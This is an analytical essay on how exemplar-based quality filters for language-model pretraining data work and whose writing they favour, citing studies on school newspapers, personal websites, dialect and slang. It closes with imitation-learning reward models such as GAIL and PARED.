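All these developers judged their filters by benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* dispenses with the intermediate step and uses questions from the benchmarks as the exemplars. The researchers, at Apple, call the method benchmark-targeted ranking, and it has three steps:

1. Compute embeddings for more than 14,000 benchmark questions and for 10 million web pages.
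2. Let each question rank the pages by similarity, and score each page by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the pages in the top tenth, and use it on the whole crawl.

The second step favors specialized pages. A page must be in the top 0.002 percent of matches for one question, but it can be irrelevant to all the others. When the researchers instead scored pages by their average similarity to all the questions, accuracy dropped from 62.2 to 58.2.

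The researchers took the questions from the practice sets that accompany the benchmarks. In one of their two web crawls, they also removed pages that overlapped with the real tests. Targeting ten benchmarks this way matched the accuracy of the best existing filters with 35 to 55 percent of the computing. The judges here are the people who wrote or collected the questions, and the researchers who chose the ten benchmarks and gave each an equal number of examples.

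The choice of target has a large effect on the model's scores. When the researchers aimed only at MMLU, the model scored 53.0 on MMLU and 59.2 on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. When they aimed only at Lambada, it scored 75.5 on Lambada and 26.2 on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

*MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a small model for phones and other devices, still used a reference collection but chose its contents by measured performance. It took a one-billion-parameter model that had nearly finished training, trained it on another 10 billion tokens, about 30 percent of them from a candidate collection, and measured how much its test scores rose. This took about 110 hours of processor time, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens. The collections that helped became exemplars, including OpenHermes, ELI5, textbooks written by language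 models, real educational materials, and pages that a language model had graded above 4.

The MiniCPM team criticizes hand-picked exemplars for "subjective biases" and says that its own procedure selects "impartially". The procedure does remove one source of bias, because a researcher's favorite collection is used only if it does well in testing. But people still nominated the candidates, and the tests used to choose between them mostly covered school knowledge and common sense. Models trained on the filtered text averaged 45.9 on nine English tests, against 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for the web text before either filter, so the method works by its own measure.

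### Exemplars for other languages

Most of these collections began in English, and developers working in other languages have had to decide how much of the recipe to keep. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built filters for 20 languages. They wanted exemplars that were informative, well structured and available in many languages, and settled on these:

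- MMLU, which professional translators had put into 14 other languages
- Include, a set of questions from academic and professional exams in 44 languages
- OpenAssistant, a set of conversations with an assistant, written partly by volunteers and partly by models
- Aya, which combines prompts and answers that people wrote in 65 languages with a far larger collection that software generated from templates

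Messmer and colleagues took several steps against English bias. They trained a separate classifier for each language, and the Include exams test regional as well as general knowledge. They also warn that translated tests can miss cultural nuances. But they still use DataComp-LM's overall standard, under which a good page resembles a question with its answer or an instruction with its response. Requiring a collection to exist in many languages also favors international AI projects over national ones.

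The generated material was also uneven. The researchers had to discard 37 percent of the samples in the Arabic part of the large Aya collection because they contained a marker for text that the software couldn't represent.

Turki and colleagues, from the same laboratory, extended this set in 2026 with 75,000 conversations between people and GPT-4, synthetic training data from a European model, and two collections based on Wikipedia. They start from the hypothesis that quality is objective and can be measured by how much information a text carries and how logically coherent it is. Tatariya and colleagues, by contrast, call data quality inherently subjective. Turki and colleagues' experiments can't settle which view is right, because the team measured density and coherence only through exemplars it had selected for those traits. Someone who valued humor or candor would have chosen different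 ones.

The clearest case of an English-language practice carried into another language comes from Arabic. To make an Arabic version of FineWeb-Edu, AlOtaibi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, grade 100,000 Arabic pages. They tested FineWeb-Edu's original English prompt and an Arabic translation on 10,000 pages, and kept the English prompt because the model gave lower grades and followed the instructions less well with the Arabic one.

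That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it also determined how lenient the grading would be. The model graded more strictly when given the same criteria in Arabic, and the researchers did not train models on both selections to find out whether the stricter grades were wrong. The filter raised average accuracy on Arabic tests only slightly, from 34.0 to 34.7 percent. In a later comparison, the same recipe's scores had a standard deviation of 0.35 across three runs.

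They also built three filters that used Arabic Wikipedia as an exemplar set, alone or with other collections, and tested them on 52 pages that people had labeled. The filter that used only Wikipedia was right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. The best filter, which added an already cleaned Arabic web collection and used a different background set, was right 90 percent of the time. Because both sets changed, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the exemplars.

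### The defence that developers use what works

A developer could reply that this history attaches too much meaning to the exemplars. Li and colleagues never claim that forum answers are the best writing on the web. They trained a model with each of several collections and kept the collection whose model scored highest. If another collection had done better, they would presumably have used it. On this view, ELI5 is only a filtering tool and doesn't express anyone's values.

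Much of this is right. Testing overturned a years-old habit despite Wikipedia's prestige. Others can also check test results, unlike a developer's feeling about good prose. Asking people to label documents worked no better. The gains also extended beyond the targeted benchmarks. When the Apple researchers aimed at 39 benchmarks, the model scored 65.0 on ten others, compared with 63.3 for unfiltered text. Nearly everyone who uses a language model wants it to understand a passage and know some facts.

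But "what works" is short for "what raises the average on these tests". Suppose a developer has n tests, and A₁(E) is the accuracy on the first test of a model trained on text that exemplar set E selects. The developer looks for the E that maximises

w₁A₁(E) + w₂A₂(E) + … + wₙAₙ(E)

where each w is the weight given to a test, usually the same for all. The search for E may be perfectly impartial. Somebody still picked the tests and the weights, and with other tests a different E can win.

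The Apple researchers showed this directly by training 7-billion-parameter models on text selected using three exemplar sets, then testing each model on the ten standard benchmarks and the 39 others.

| Exemplars | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Questions from the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 64.8 | 46.3 |

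The set that ranks first on the standard benchmarks ranks last on the others. The second row has a slight advantage in the last column because the researchers used all the available questions from the 39 benchmarks as exemplars, including test questions. The third row also beats the first but uses none of those questions as exemplars, so this advantage can't explain its result. The researchers cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

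In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe Li and colleagues' classifier as widely used, but report that it keeps too little text about code. Models trained on its selection were worse at predicting code than models trained on text the researchers had selected for variety. Li and colleagues had noticed that their model was relatively weak at code and mathematics, and attributed this to their focus on language understanding. The exemplars had worked well for the abilities that the tests measured. Developers can fix such a weakness by adding text from elsewhere, as Li and colleagues did with code, but only if a test reveals it. None of the ten standard benchmarks scores how well a model talks someone through a personal problem, so they can't show that a page of good advice is worth including.

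Tests can also fail to separate two exemplar sets. The second and third sets in the table perform almost identically in both columns, yet only 32 percent of their top-ranked documents are the same. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, found another near-tie when they compared four classifiers using models with a billion parameters. The classifier based on OpenHermes and ELI5 scored 51.4, and one based on a Llama model's grades scored 51.3. Benchmark-targeted ranking scored 53.8, and a classifier built on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored 49.5. Six of the nine tests were among the ten that the Apple researchers had aimed at with benchmark-targeted ranking, which may have helped its score.

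Developers can use model performance to rule out a bad set of reference texts, but it may not identify a single best one. When two sets lead to equally good performance, the developer has to choose on other grounds, such as cost, convenience, or a view about which kind of text the model ought to learn from.

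## Whose writing the filters keep and discard

Two exemplar sets can lead to equally good test scores while keeping different people's writing. Benchmarks don't measure this difference, because a model's answers to science questions don't show who wrote its training text. To measure it, researchers have run filters on writing whose authors they know something about and checked whose pages score well.

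The usual exemplars were written and chosen by a fairly narrow set of people. Gururangan and colleagues gathered what was known about them. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit users were male and 59 percent were between 18 and 29. In OpenWebText, an open copy of OpenAI's earliest collection of Reddit-linked pages, 1 percent of the websites supply 75 percent of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supply the most. Comparatively few Wikipedia editors are women or come from rural areas. This alone doesn't prove that a filter will discard everyone else's writing. The density ratio can produce results that nobody would guess from reading the exemplars, so finding out requires running the filter and checking what it discards.

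### Scores for high school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues wanted authors from different backgrounds doing the same kind of writing, so they used American high school newspapers. They collected articles from schools that used the same website template, kept those published from 2010 to 2019, and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. They used each school's location to look up census figures for the surrounding area. They then scored every article with their copy of the GPT-3 filter, which gives scores from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 points.

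They expected schools in wealthier areas to score higher, because those schools can afford newspapers that look more like professional journalism. The scores bore this out. To separate the influences, the researchers ran a regression, which estimates how much each feature matters when the others stay the same, on the average scores of 968 schools. A school's score rose by about 1 point with any of these changes:

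- a fall of 14 percentage points in the rural share of the county's population
- a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

Gururangan and colleagues call the individual effects "relatively modest", but the effects add up. The table applies their estimates to two hypothetical public schools near opposite ends of the range.

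| Feature | First school | Second school | Gap in predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of county | 0% | 100% | 6.9 points |
| Adults with a degree | 65% | 15% | 3.0 points |
| Median home value | $600,000 | $150,000 | 2.0 points |
| Students | 1,600 | 400 | 1.2 points |

The predicted gap is about 13 points. Actual gaps would often differ, because the regression accounts for only 14 percent of the variation in average scores between schools (R² = 0.14).

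It is also hard to tell which difference between places matters. When Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, a higher share was associated with much lower scores, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so the regression can't cleanly separate the two. They left the vote out of their main analysis because they thought wealth and geography were more likely to influence students' writing than their parents' politics were. That choice is sensible, but it rests on judgment rather than a result. In another version, they added each school's racial makeup and found that the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect, the share of Asian students had a positive one, and home values again lost their significance.

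The filter scores pieces from their words alone, without ZIP codes or votes, so the researchers analysed 10,000 opinion pieces to see which words mattered. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sports scored about 25 points higher than one about food. A student's choice of subject could therefore affect the score more than all the differences between the two schools in the table. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The effect of length depends on the exemplars, since Nait Saada and colleagues found the opposite with a collection of short answers.

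The sample leaves out schools without a website, which are probably the poorest, and schools rich enough to build their own sites. Teachers presumably edited some of the articles. Student journalism is also a small part of the web, so the same pattern may not hold for forums or blogs.

### Comparison with other standards of good writing

Better-funded schools may produce better newspapers. If so, the filter may be measuring quality, and the link with wealth comes from American schools rather than from the filter. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by comparing the filter's scores with three other standards.

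They first tested whether the filter gives accurate news higher scores. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking site rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ statistically significantly, as one would expect of a filter that only counts words and short phrases.

Next they ran the filter on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a widely used test of English as a foreign language. The correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The essay question affected the filter's scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel question tends to draw out personal experience, while the advertising question sounds more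 like a topic for a newspaper column.

Their last standard was the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning prose, and lower even than fan fiction. Some of the winning books came from the same collection that supplied the filter's examples, which should have given them an advantage.

These checks make it hard to defend the scores as a general measure of good writing. The researchers say the filter encodes a language ideology, sociolinguists' term for the shared and often unspoken beliefs that people use to justify treating some kinds of language as better than others. They say the same of the other standards, and cite a 2016 count which found that 84 percent of Pulitzers had gone to white authors and 84 percent to men. They argue that every corpus embodies some language ideology, so none is general-purpose, and developers can only choose one that suits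 their purpose and disclose that choice.

The term "ideology" fits because the filter treats one way of writing as more worth learning from, whether or not anyone at OpenAI held a view about rural teenagers. Gururangan and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that the filter reinforces the belief that text by wealthy, urban and educated people is more valuable, but their regression shows only a loose association with wealth. The filter's preference for formal writing about public affairs is much better established.

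### Are the effects too small to matter?

The filter wasn't designed to sort students by income, and it mostly doesn't. A school's surroundings explain 14 percent of the variation in schools' average scores (R² = 0.14), leaving 86 percent unexplained. They would explain even less of the difference between two articles, because individual articles vary more than school averages.

But developers use the scores to set a cutoff, and a strict one can turn a small average difference into a large difference in what survives. Suppose two equally large groups of writers have scores that follow bell curves of the same shape, but the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores). Group membership then explains only about 2 percent of the variation in scores. If half of the first group's pages pass the cutoff, 38 percent of the second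 group's do too. A stricter cutoff that keeps 10 percent of the first group's pages keeps only 5.7 percent of the second group's, which is 43 percent fewer than it would keep if the second group's scores matched the first's.

So a low R² does not by itself show that a filter treats groups alike. The calculation also does not show that the GPT-3 filter discarded many rural students' articles. Gururangan and colleagues report average scores rather than the share of each school's articles that would pass, and OpenAI's random rule let some low-scoring pages through. Settling the question would require counting how many of each group's pages survive at the cutoff a developer actually used.

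### What happens when only the exemplars change

*AboutMe* comes close to doing this, on a much larger scale. The researchers, who included Gururangan, searched Common Crawl for websites with a page describing their creator and found 10.3 million. Programs extracted from these pages the site's main topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organization, the person's occupation, and the country. The researchers then ran another random page from each site through ten filters. Some were rules or language detectors, but four were classifiers trained by the same method and with the same background set, but with different exemplars, so any difference between those four must come from the exemplars.

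For each classifier, the researchers looked at the pages with the top tenth and bottom tenth of scores. If a filter took no account of occupation, about 10 percent of each occupation's pages would fall in each group. The table gives the actual percentages for the topics and occupations at the extremes.

| Exemplars | Topics most often in the top tenth | Occupations most often in the top tenth | Occupations most often in the bottom tenth |
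|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Research and universities 26%, film 25% | Laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News 32%, books 20% | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News 28%, clubs 23% | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
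| GPT-3 mixture | News 27%, film 24% | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |

A developer who switches the exemplar set from Wikipedia to Reddit links will keep far fewer pages by opera singers and far more by programmers. With Wikipedia as the exemplar set, about 20 percent of pages by people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama" scored in the bottom tenth, one of the highest shares for any group.

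Home inspectors' pages scored poorly under all four exemplar sets. The web has a great many pages about houses, cleaning and property, but encyclopedias and news sites have few, so such pages get a low density ratio. Switching between these familiar sets wouldn't help much.

A page's score depended on its vocabulary as well as its topic. Among occupations that a filter already scored highly, pages that used more of the occupation's vocabulary scored higher still. Among occupations that scored badly, using more of that vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score further. If a filter scores carpentry badly, a carpenter's detailed page about joinery could therefore score lower than a vague one.

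Every filter, including the rules and language detectors, kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because organizations can pay people to write and edit. The gap was partly because organizations run most of the sites that sell products, which score poorly. But individuals still did better within the same topic under every filter except the one based on pages that Wikipedia cites. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

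The scores also had no significant relationship with the wealth of the country a site came from. This is compatible with the school newspaper finding, which compared neighborhoods within one country. The sample contains only English pages by people with websites, who are unlikely to be typical of the population in a poor country. Pages from Asia scored low with several filters, but the clearest problem was with the language detectors. One was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, often because the page mixed languages or contained local names. Language detection happens before the exemplars are used, so a developer could lose those pages however carefully they chose the exemplars.

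The researchers found a small but significant link with occupational prestige, in the direction Gururangan and colleagues would predict. But when they compared topic, region, length and type of author in one regression, many topics had stronger effects than any of the other factors, particularly for the quality classifiers. On this evidence, a likeness score selects mainly by subject and style, and it keeps more writing from some groups than others because they write about different things in different ways.

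*AboutMe* can't show whether the filters' effects differ by writers' race or gender, because the researchers avoided inferring either. They also tested each filter alone, while developers usually run several in sequence.

### Newer filters

OpenAI built its filter in 2020, and the most widely used ones now work differently. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from pages that a language model had graded for educational value, without an encyclopedia as the reference. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that pages scored higher after a model rewrote them in Wikipedia's style, which suggests that the preference for encyclopedia style remains.

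According to the paper's summary, rewriting would reverse 7 percent of FineWeb-Edu's decisions, but the detailed results put the figure at 6 percent, counting pages that scored 2 or less in their original form and passed a cutoff of 3 once rewritten. The figure of just over 7 percent is for one of two similar filters from Nvidia. Rewriting raised the average score by more than 0.4 points on both Nvidia filters and by 0.3 on FineWeb-Edu, so the problem is not limited to one classifier. It also raised the average score in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested, using 20,000 pages from each.

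In this experiment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared each page with another version of itself. The content was supposed to stay the same, so style should account for the change in score. The school newspapers and personal websites don't allow style to be separated in this way. Different schools write about different things, for example, so a gap in their scores could come from subject, style or competence.

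The experiment lacked a useful control, though. Rewriting a messy web page in any clear style would tidy it up, and a filter might score it higher for that alone. If the researchers had also rewritten the pages as well-edited personal letters, comparing the two versions would have isolated the effect of the encyclopedia style. The experiment shows that presentation affects an "educational" score, but not how much of the gain comes from sounding like Wikipedia.

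*Data Caricatures* measured how often African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many, though not all, Black Americans use, appears in 12 training corpora. A detection program identified it in 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb, a general collection. In FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face made by filtering FineWeb, the share was 0.0009 percent, roughly one thirty-third as much. The researchers also tested 16 filters, and most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language, especially when the text came from social media or song lyrics.

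The exact percentages are unreliable. Three native speakers checked a sample of the program's matches in C4, another corpus. They saw features of African American Language in 45 percent of the texts the program had matched with low confidence, but in only 23 percent of those it had matched with the highest confidence. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a filter might reasonably discard. The drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu is so large that some real loss of African American Language seems likely, but these figures don't establish how much.

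### Filters built from examples of bad text

Developers also build filters from examples of text they don't want. They collect toxic or hateful text, train a classifier to recognise more of it, and discard pages that score high for likeness to the examples. These classifiers can make a mistake similar to the quality filter's. They may learn to treat a group's vocabulary as a sign of abuse because abusers use the same words.

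Critics often discuss such classifiers together with word lists, which use no examples or scores and discard any text containing a listed term. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. One list, from the image company Shutterstock, contains sexual vocabulary, and the other, from Hatebase, contains slurs. One classifier, from *Dolma*, was trained on a set of toxic comments, and the other, HateBERT, on text from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each filter flagged for removal.

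| Filter | Type | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | Word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma | Classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | Classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The large gaps are all in the first row. The Shutterstock list also flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1 percent. The Dolma classifier treated some groups unequally too, flagging 50.9 percent of the sentences about people questioning their gender, more than twice its rate for men. But most of the unequal treatment by filters in this study came from a written list that anyone can read. Such a list is easier to criticise than a set of examples, but it isn't necessarily a better specification.

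These percentages don't show how much text a developer would lose. According to the paper, the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, which inflates the rates and makes comparisons between groups less reliable. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, give a better idea of the scale. They ran seven filters on ordinary samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each filter would remove. The Shutterstock list removed 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men and 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1 percent of any group's mentions, though usually more of women's.

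Stranisci and Hardmeier also included two quality filters, which had the opposite effect. A classifier with OpenWebText as its exemplars removed 44.6 percent of the mentions of Western men and 33.1 percent of the mentions of Western women. With Wikipedia as the exemplars, the figures were 15.1 and 12.7 percent. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't explain why the filters removed a larger share of the mentions of men. The result doesn't fit the assumption that quality filters always work against the less powerful group, but it concerns the people mentioned in a text, not its writers, and the sample includes only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database.

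The same comparison shows that developers can't rely on a quality filter to remove abuse. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55 percent of all sentences, but 69 percent of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged.

Stranisci and colleagues gave 500 sentences to two linguistics students, who would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. That figure may not generalize, because there were only two readers and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The study also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers once a system is in use. All three had learned from labeled examples, yet they flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, so learning from examples doesn't reliably prevent this kind of error.

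A dataset of slang shows the error more directly, because its sentences are known to be harmless. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences using more than 500 terms of queer slang, mainly from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. They labeled the sentences themselves, and 33 volunteers checked a sample. The Dolma classifier flagged 7.8 percent of these sentences as toxic, and a version of HateBERT that other researchers had trained further flagged 31.2 percent. Reclaimed slurs and drag terms such as "throw shade" both caused many of the mistakes. On a separate set that included harmful sentences, the Dolma classifier caught only 29 percent of the harmful ones.

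### Effects on models and on people

Critics of quality filters often treat three claims as one: that filters score some people's writing higher than others', that this changes the trained model, and that the change harms people. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

The evidence about scores is strong, at least for subject and style. Gururangan and colleagues found large differences between topics in one kind of writing, *AboutMe* found them across millions of websites while changing only the exemplars, and the rewriting experiment found that presentation affected the score of the same page. The evidence for social groups is more mixed. American school newspapers from wealthy and urban areas had an advantage, but personal websites from richer countries did not, and filtering removed more mentions of men than of women.

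A filter changes the model trained on the text it selects. Test scores moved by several points when Li and colleagues changed only the exemplars. It is still uncertain whether a model handles a group's language badly when the filter gives that group's writing low scores. Most studies of whose writing filters discard can't answer this, because the researchers scored text but didn't train models on what the filters kept.

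In an early study, Veloso and colleagues measured how well a one-billion-parameter model trained on the Dolma corpus predicted sentences containing each queer slang term. They compared the results with the scores that Dolma's own quality and toxicity filters gave those sentences. The model was worse at predicting terms whose sentences had low quality scores, while toxicity scores had no significant relationship with its performance. The researchers suggest that the quality filter, not the toxicity filter, may have kept queer slang out of the training data.

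The correlation has another plausible explanation. Short, informal sentences full of rare words are hard for any model to predict, and they would also score low on most quality filters, so the correlation could appear even if the filter had removed nothing. A firmer test would compare two models trained with the same recipe, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

In the study's rough comparison of this kind, models trained on a Common Crawl mixture generally predicted the slang better than models trained on a FineWeb mixture, but these corpora differ in more than their quality filters. Every model in the comparison did worse on slang from Black and Latine communities than on slang with no particular ethnic origin, so choosing another of these corpora wouldn't have removed the gap.

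Ziems and colleagues review evidence that language models work less well for speakers of non-standard varieties of English, in tasks from translation to answering questions. They call this a quality-of-service harm and warn that it could affect people's wages as employers adopt the technology. They name quality filtering as one cause, along with the way developers collect web pages, write instructions and gather human preferences. The poorer service is well documented, but the studies they cite don't show how much of it comes from the filters, because they compare a model's performance for different speakers without varying the filter.

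Keeping more of a group's text wouldn't always help the group, either. *AboutMe* points out that some writers would rather not have their pages used for training. The native speakers who worked on *Data Caricatures* judged more than a quarter of the African American Language they found in C4 potentially inappropriate for a model to generate, though they often disagreed about which texts. Veloso and colleagues found signs that models better at predicting queer slang were more biased against queer people, though the correlation was weak enough to be chance. If it is real, the reason may be that much of the relevant text online is hostile or written by outsiders. When they trained a model further on their own collection of harmless sentences, it got better at the slang and less biased. A filter that accounts for who is using a group's words, and how, may therefore help the group more than one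 that lets through more pages containing those words.

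## Reward models that score answers by likeness to demonstrations

A score for likeness to demonstrations has to be more robust when developers use it as a reward than when they use it to filter pretraining data. A filter uses the score once, to keep or discard a page, and the page doesn't change in response. When the score is a reward, training changes the model in whatever ways raise its score, including ways that nobody intended.

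### Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward and training finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of expert behaviour and looks for a reward under which the expert does better than anyone else. Many early methods were slow because they reran reinforcement learning each time they adjusted the reward.

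Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and used its output to train the learner. The method is called adversarial because the learner improves by fooling the discriminator. They tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On one of them, moving a humanoid figure, a learner that simply copied the expert's actions never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance, while adversarial imitation matched the expert with every amount of data they tried.

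For a language model, let z stand for the features of an answer. The discriminator gives each answer a number D(z) between 0 and 1, and fitting it means finding the D that maximises

E_expert[log D(z)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(z))]

where E_expert is an average over the demonstrations and E_policy an average over the policy's own answers. The first term is largest when demonstrations score near 1, and the second when the policy's answers score near 0. (Ho and Ermon gave the learner the high scores, but most modern software does the opposite, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).) The ideal discriminator is

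D(z) = p_expert(z) / (p_expert(z) + p_policy(z))

This has the same form as the score of an ideal quality filter. A common reward is log D(z), which is close to 0 when an answer is almost certainly a demonstration and becomes more negative the less the answer looks like one.

The background set is now the model itself, so the reward changes as the model improves. Suppose 60 percent of the demonstrations advise the user to see a professional. The table shows how the ideal reward for an answer with or without that advice depends on how often the model already gives it.

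| Share of the policy's answers with the advice | Reward with the advice | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.29 | −1.10 |
| 60% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | −0.92 | −0.22 |

At first, answers that include the advice get a higher reward. When the policy gives the advice as often as the experts do, including it makes no difference to the reward, and if the policy gives it more often than they do, answers without it get a higher reward. This correction happens only if the developer keeps refitting the discriminator to the policy's latest answers. If the developer freezes the discriminator at the first row, answers with the advice always get a higher reward, and training pushes their share towards 100 percent. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which slows this down and preserves some of that model's existing behaviour.

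Refitting can also overcorrect. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) describe an expert who chooses one kind of answer 80 percent of the time, while the policy's latest batch does so only 20 percent of the time. If the reward is the logarithm of the density ratio, the expert's preferred answer scores 2.77 higher than the alternative. The gap falls to 2.01 if half the background set comes from earlier batches in which the policy chose each kind equally often. In their experiments at Meta, mixing in older answers raised win rates with AI judges by 1 to 2 percentage points. The gain is small, but the example shows that a developer can change the reward without changing the demonstrations.

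### PARED's separate rewards for adults and children

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) applies adversarial imitation to the problem of how an assistant should respond to adults and to children, which has no correct answer to check against. Its method, PARED, has four steps.

1. They took 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, half from its helpfulness portion and half from its harmlessness portion. GPT-5.1 answered each one twice, once under instructions for adult users and once under instructions for children, which gave 4,000 demonstrations.
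2. They reduced every answer to eight features: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another model, the answer's length, and its shares of five topics that a statistical program had found in the texts.
3. For each audience, they fitted a logistic regression to separate the demonstrations from the policy's answers. It uses the eight features, their squares and the product of every pair, so it has 44 weights.
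4. They trained a single policy for both audiences. A short label in the prompt, "Population: A" or "Population: B", indicated the audience, and they refitted both discriminators as the policy changed.

To measure the results, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, choose the better of two answers. It judged each pair in both orders, and they excluded pairs where the order changed its choice.

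The researchers ran their first test without training the policy. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and they compared the answer with the highest PARED score to another picked at random. The highest-scoring answer won 58.2 percent of the time overall, 62.7 percent for children and 54.1 percent for adults, though the adult result could be chance.

That is a modest result, given how well the discriminators could tell demonstrations from GPT-OSS answers. When shown one of each, they scored the demonstration higher 83 percent of the time for adults and 91 percent for children. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. A control experiment suggests another reason. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the audience instructions and one without, the figure dropped to 68 percent. The discriminators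 had probably learned in part to recognise GPT-5.1, which does not help them choose among answers that all come from a different model.

The researchers then used the score as a reward and compared it with a simpler one, the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which uses no demonstrations. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B from Alibaba and Gemma 3 4B from Google, starting either from the published assistant ("instruct") version or from a version first trained to imitate the 4,000 demonstrations. The table shows how often each trained model beat its instruct version.

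| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Average of the two scores, from instruct | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED, from instruct | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Average of the two scores, after imitation | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED, after imitation | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Scoring answers against the demonstrations helped in one of these four comparisons, the last row for Qwen. The model had already imitated the demonstrations, and using them again for scoring with PARED improved it further, for both adults and children. Starting from the instruct version of Qwen, PARED did no better than the plain average. On Gemma, the plain average did clearly better from both starting points.

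It is also unclear whether the Qwen model improved by becoming more like the demonstrations. The distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' features roughly tripled during the training that followed imitation, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Answers also grew longer, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

### The value choices in PARED

The title of the paper refers to imitating humans, but no human wrote the demonstrations. The researchers and several AI models made the choices that determined what counted as a good answer:

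- GPT-5.1 wrote every "expert" answer, so its own habits count as expert behaviour along with whatever the researchers asked for.
- The researchers wrote the instructions that GPT-5.1 followed. With adults it should lean towards helping, and it should comply if one asks how to bypass parental controls. With children it must refuse if a topic is "even a bit controversial" and direct the child to a trusted adult.
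- They divided users into two audiences. The second covers children of about 9 to 13 and anyone else who is "highly vulnerable", so a vulnerable adult gets a child's answers, and a 16-year-old fits neither description well.
- They chose the eight features. Honesty and warmth are not among them, so PARED can reward these only so far as they affect the other features.
- Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, scored helpfulness and harmlessness under written rules. A refusal gets 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness even when the request is dangerous. Saying only "I can't help with that" to someone who wants kidnapping instructions gets 9 or 10 for harmlessness. Neither set of rules mentions the audience.
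- Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which answers won, under instructions to prefer "safer, more conservative" behaviour for children.

The judge's instructions closely resemble the ones GPT-5.1 had followed. A high win rate on the children's prompts therefore means the policy became cautious in roughly the way the researchers wanted. A parent who thinks a 12-year-old deserves a straight answer about a controversial subject could judge the same answers to be worse.

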